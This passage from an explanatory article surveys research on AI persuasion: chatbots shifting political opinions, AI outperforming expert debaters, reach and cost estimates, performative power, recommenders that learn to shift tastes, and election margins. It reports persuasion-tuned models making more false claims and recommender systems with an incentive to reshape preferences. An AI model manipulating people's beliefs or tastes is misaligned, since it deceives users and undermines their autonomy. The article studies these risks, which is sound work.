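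A steady drift is harder to handle. If growing distrust lowers the vaccination rate by 1 point a year, a service with the same estimate will always be about 2 points short. If distrust lowers the rate by 3 points a year and the budget only covers enough extra payment to raise it by 2, the gap widens by a point every year, however good the estimate is.

### Conversation as a lever

Language models can forecast responses and run tests, and a chatbot can also do the persuading itself. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Each model was instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition,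 the conversation raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

Several changes made the models more persuasive:

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 points |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 points |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
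| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 points |

The researchers trained another model on past conversations to predict how much each draft reply would change the participant's opinion, and used these predictions to choose among the drafts. This made a small open model more persuasive, by nearly as much as GPT-4o improved from its older version to its newer one, so persuasive AI does not require the resources of a large company.

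The information about participants included their initial opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, nine demographic and political facts. No way of using it added more than 1 point, which supports the view that moving an average requires little advance knowledge of individuals. But the models did respond to what each person wrote, and conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message from the same model.

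The most persuasive models and instructions produced the most factual claims, but a larger share of those claims was false. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would raise the effect to 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to have helped. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

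### Debaters, canvassers and donations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people competing for prizes of up to £1,000. The models moved opinions by about 12.9 points, compared with 8.3 for 56 elite debaters (including four world champions), 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary recruits.

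The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from writing more, and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and pace, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

To get the right length, the researchers used feedback steering on the models themselves, which followed word limits only loosely. Each day they set a new limit:

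limit = (E − p·M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the target average, M is the average length so far, and p is the share of the data already collected. With a target of 51 words, if the first 40% of the data averaged 60 words, the researchers would ask for 45 in the rest. The final average was 55. They came fairly close without controlling the length of any single message, but unlike a language model given a word limit, a voter may have good reasons to resist a campaign.

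The AI also did better at raising money than canvassers from a fundraising firm. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser increased it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. The earlier British study found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

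Changing opinions is also different from changing actions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 conditions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, though a moderate correlation can't be ruled out with so few conditions. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the increase in signatures came mostly from people who did. Anyone who wanted to steer behaviour would therefore have to measure it directly, because an estimate of b based on opinions could be badly wrong.

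### Paid listeners and free ones

All these participants were paid to take part. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) also measured how many people would talk to a political chatbot outside a survey. In their survey experiments, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos. On one immigration question, both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and by about 5 points five weeks later.

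The researchers then advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms. Of 8,253 people who saw an advertisement offering $1 for a conversation, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two statements to the chatbot. If an advertiser reached 130 million Americans with the same response rate, and each conversation had the lasting 5-point effect, the campaign would gain about 57,000 votes, or 0.04% of the people reached. Even if each conversation had the 12.9-point effect of the newer models, and the effect did not fade before the election, the gain would be about 0.11%.

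Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per vote gained, compared with $100 for video advertisements. This comparison is weak evidence that chatbots are cheaper. It assumes that the chatbot would keep its full effect outside the survey but that the advertisements would keep only 1% of theirs, the lowest figure any of 12 experts suggested. The median expert suggested 14%, which would reduce the cost per vote gained for advertisements to about $7.

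The 0.9% response to an advertisement is a poor guide to how many people a company with an existing audience could reach. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, and some ask them about politics, so the chatbots' makers don't need advertisements to start those conversations.

### Learning what people do and changing it

Navigation apps give a simple example of performative prediction. If an app predicts a jam on the main road and enough drivers take another route, the jam may never form. *Performative Prediction* (2023) uses traffic to explain a related idea, performative power, which measures how much a platform can change its users' behaviour.

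Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it as

P = the largest value, over all actions f open to the firm, of the average of dist(z, z_f)

For each user, z is some measure of current behaviour, such as minutes spent on a type of video, and z_f is what it would be if the firm took action f. The distance between z and z_f is the size of the change, and the average is taken over all users and over random variation.

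Performative power counts changes in users' behaviour in either direction, so it can exceed a firm's ability to move an average in a chosen direction. Suppose a new ranking makes half the users watch ten minutes more and the other half ten minutes less. The firm's power is then at least ten minutes, although average viewing has not changed. An average treatment effect cannot exceed P for the same measure, so any experiment that finds one gives a minimum for the firm's power.

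A firm can make its predictions more accurate by learning from users' existing behaviour, or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm which only learns will have an average loss (a measure of prediction error) at most

4·L·P

higher than a firm which chooses the best combination of learning and steering. L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as behaviour changes. A firm with little power therefore has little to gain from steering.

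In the model, alternatives reduce a firm's power. If two firms offer interchangeable services and users always choose the better deal, neither firm has any power. Real platforms are less interchangeable, because people cannot easily take their friends and history with them.

In the model, a platform has more power over its users when it tailors decisions to each one. A single standard, such as a minimum video length for promotion, mainly affects creators who fall just short of it, but a separate standard for each creator can push all of them as far as they are willing to go. The small benefit from personal information in the chatbot experiments is consistent with this, because the same factual argument could affect many different people.

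Hardt and colleagues show how outsiders can measure a platform's power from estimates of how an item's position affects clicks. In search advertising, moving an advertisement to the top position produced about 0.0048 extra clicks per display, an increase of 21%.

### Recommenders that change tastes

A recommender system might also learn to change what people like. Suppose it makes 100 recommendations a month, and users click on 50 of them when the videos match their present tastes. A different selection gets only 40 clicks in the first month but narrows people's tastes so that they click on 60 a month afterwards. A system that maximises clicks over one month will serve existing tastes. Over 12 months, changing tastes produces 700 clicks instead of 600, so a system that maximises clicks over that period would change them, even if nobody intended it to.

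A standard bandit algorithm would probably miss this opportunity because it does not account for how today's video affects next month's clicks. A system trained on long-term results could find it from average clicks alone.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that long-term training gives systems a direct incentive of this kind. It proposes predicting, before release, how a recommender would change people's preferences, and penalising changes that go beyond a "safe" range. That range could be based on how preferences would have changed without the system. The method worked in simulations.

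Simulations cannot establish how strong the incentive is in practice, because their results depend on the model of how users change. According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), researchers either borrow models of how people influence one another's opinions or learn a model from data. One borrowed assumption is that people interpret new information in favour of what they already believe. A simulation with that assumption can show opinions hardening even if real users would get bored and look for something else.

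The evidence from real users is mixed. The trial of X's algorithm and Google's long advertising experiments suggest that platforms can change habits, and perhaps opinions, for longer than a single visit. But Meta's trials of altered feeds found no detectable effect on political attitudes. None of these studies tested whether an algorithm changes people's tastes because doing so improves its score.

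People may also deliberately use a recommender this way. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that a company or an individual might do so for money, politics or ego. They would not need to wait for the algorithm to learn to do it by accident.

### Moving votes without choosing a winner

Suppose 10 million people vote in a contest between two candidates, and an AI campaign reaches half of them. If 0.2% of the people it reaches, or 10,000 voters, switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 20,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

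Suppose too that forecasts of the margin have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. In an even race, the chance of winning is

Φ(0.2 / 3) = 52.7%

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The campaign therefore raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 52.7%. It would change the winner in about one such election out of 38. If its candidate were 6 points behind in the forecast, the chance of winning would rise only from 2.3% to 2.7%.

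The campaign would need to move the margin by about 3.8 points to have a 90% chance of winning the even race, which means switching 192,000 voters instead of 10,000. The AI persuasion studies found much larger effects than this, but only measured them on people who held a conversation. The campaign would have to switch nearly 4% of everyone it reached, including those who ignored it.

Elections are also poorly suited to steering by feedback. The official count comes only once, after the campaign. A poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 3 points on the margin, so it cannot detect a 0.2-point change. A randomised test could do better, but by the usual formula it would need about a million voters per group to detect a 0.2-point increase in a candidate's share. Because ballots are secret, researchers would also have to rely on voters' own reports or compare results between whole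 districts.

The small gain matters more to an organisation that competes in many close contests. In 100 even races like this one, the same campaign would win 2.7 more seats on average. That could occasionally decide who controls a legislature, but the organisation could not choose which seats to win.

### Obstacles to steering

In the field trials, changes to defaults and prices had the strongest effects, and employers, governments and shops mostly control these. An AI cannot change them unless somebody lets it or it persuades the people in charge. Logins and identity checks also keep automated accounts out of many online services. But YouTube and Kuaishou already let AI agents change what real users see, within limits that people set, and other organisations could let AI control things that affect behaviour more, such as defaults and prices.

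Long political conversations are hard to arrange outside paid surveys. In a 2025 essay, *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Ben Tappin argues that mass influence depends on how many people see a message as well as how persuasive it is. Rankings and defaults avoid much of this problem because they affect people who give them little thought. However, the trials of altered feeds found only small effects on hostility between parties.

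A campaign can offset decay by repeating a message before its effect has gone. Suppose each conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the accumulated effect remains a month later. With monthly conversations, the effect would settle at about 17 points just after each conversation and 7 points just before the next. This assumes, perhaps far too generously, that the tenth conversation works as well as the first. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, note that researchers and pundits have generally accepted that the effects of partisan media build up with repeated exposure. An election campaign also needs its effect to last only until people vote.

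**Adaptation.** People may change their behaviour once they notice a campaign (the Lucas critique), which would reduce b in the steering model. An operator who keeps measuring can respond by pushing harder, but only until the lever reaches its limit. Knowing that a persuader is an AI does not seem to protect people much by itself. In Chen and colleagues' immigration experiment, chatbots that identified themselves as AI were as persuasive as those that claimed to be human.

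Suppose two rival campaigns want support for a law at 60% and 40%, and each pushes support halfway toward its target every week. Support settles at 50%, with each side pushing 5 points a week against the other. Both must keep increasing their efforts until one runs out of money or stronger messages. Competition may therefore leave the average unchanged while the two sides have equal resources. It protects less against a company that supplies AI to both sides, because the company can decide which positions its models will generate arguments for.

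Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative or deceptive AI techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A regulator may struggle to prove that a campaign caused a 0.2-point change, because ordinary variation would hide it. Access to a platform's own experiments would help. Hardt and colleagues' method can also give outsiders a minimum estimate of a platform's power, based on how it orders content. Neither approach would work well against a covert campaign spread across many accounts.

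### The dispute over mass manipulation

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. That year the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in the Economist that AI had hacked the operating system of human civilisation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite both in their study of expert persuaders, along with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who calls such influence "hypersuasion", and the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Don't Panic Yet*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports a survey in which 79% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about the manipulation of large-scale public opinion.

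The political scientists Brendan Nyhan, Jennifer Pan and their colleagues think such fears are probably exaggerated. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), they predict that most people will still read little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce on a large scale. Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that mass persuasion by chatbots was not yet a substantially greater threat than existing campaign methods, but warned that this could change quickly.

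In experiments since then, AI has persuaded better than skilled people in paid text conversations, which supports Altman on one point. Most of the effect disappeared within months, which supports the sceptics' doubts about lasting change. A further experiment, published in *Nature* in 2025, involved more than 2,000 participants. AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* reports that a six-minute conversation with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, but the experiment measured preferences rather than votes.

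Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many people will have such conversations, how often, and who will control them. Tappin helped run the British persuasion experiments but still argues that exposure deserves more attention than persuasiveness. Nyhan and his colleagues also expect some serious effects from AI. They think it will help groups with few resources produce material and monitor people. They also think governments that control AI development may build their preferred version of events into the systems their citizens use.
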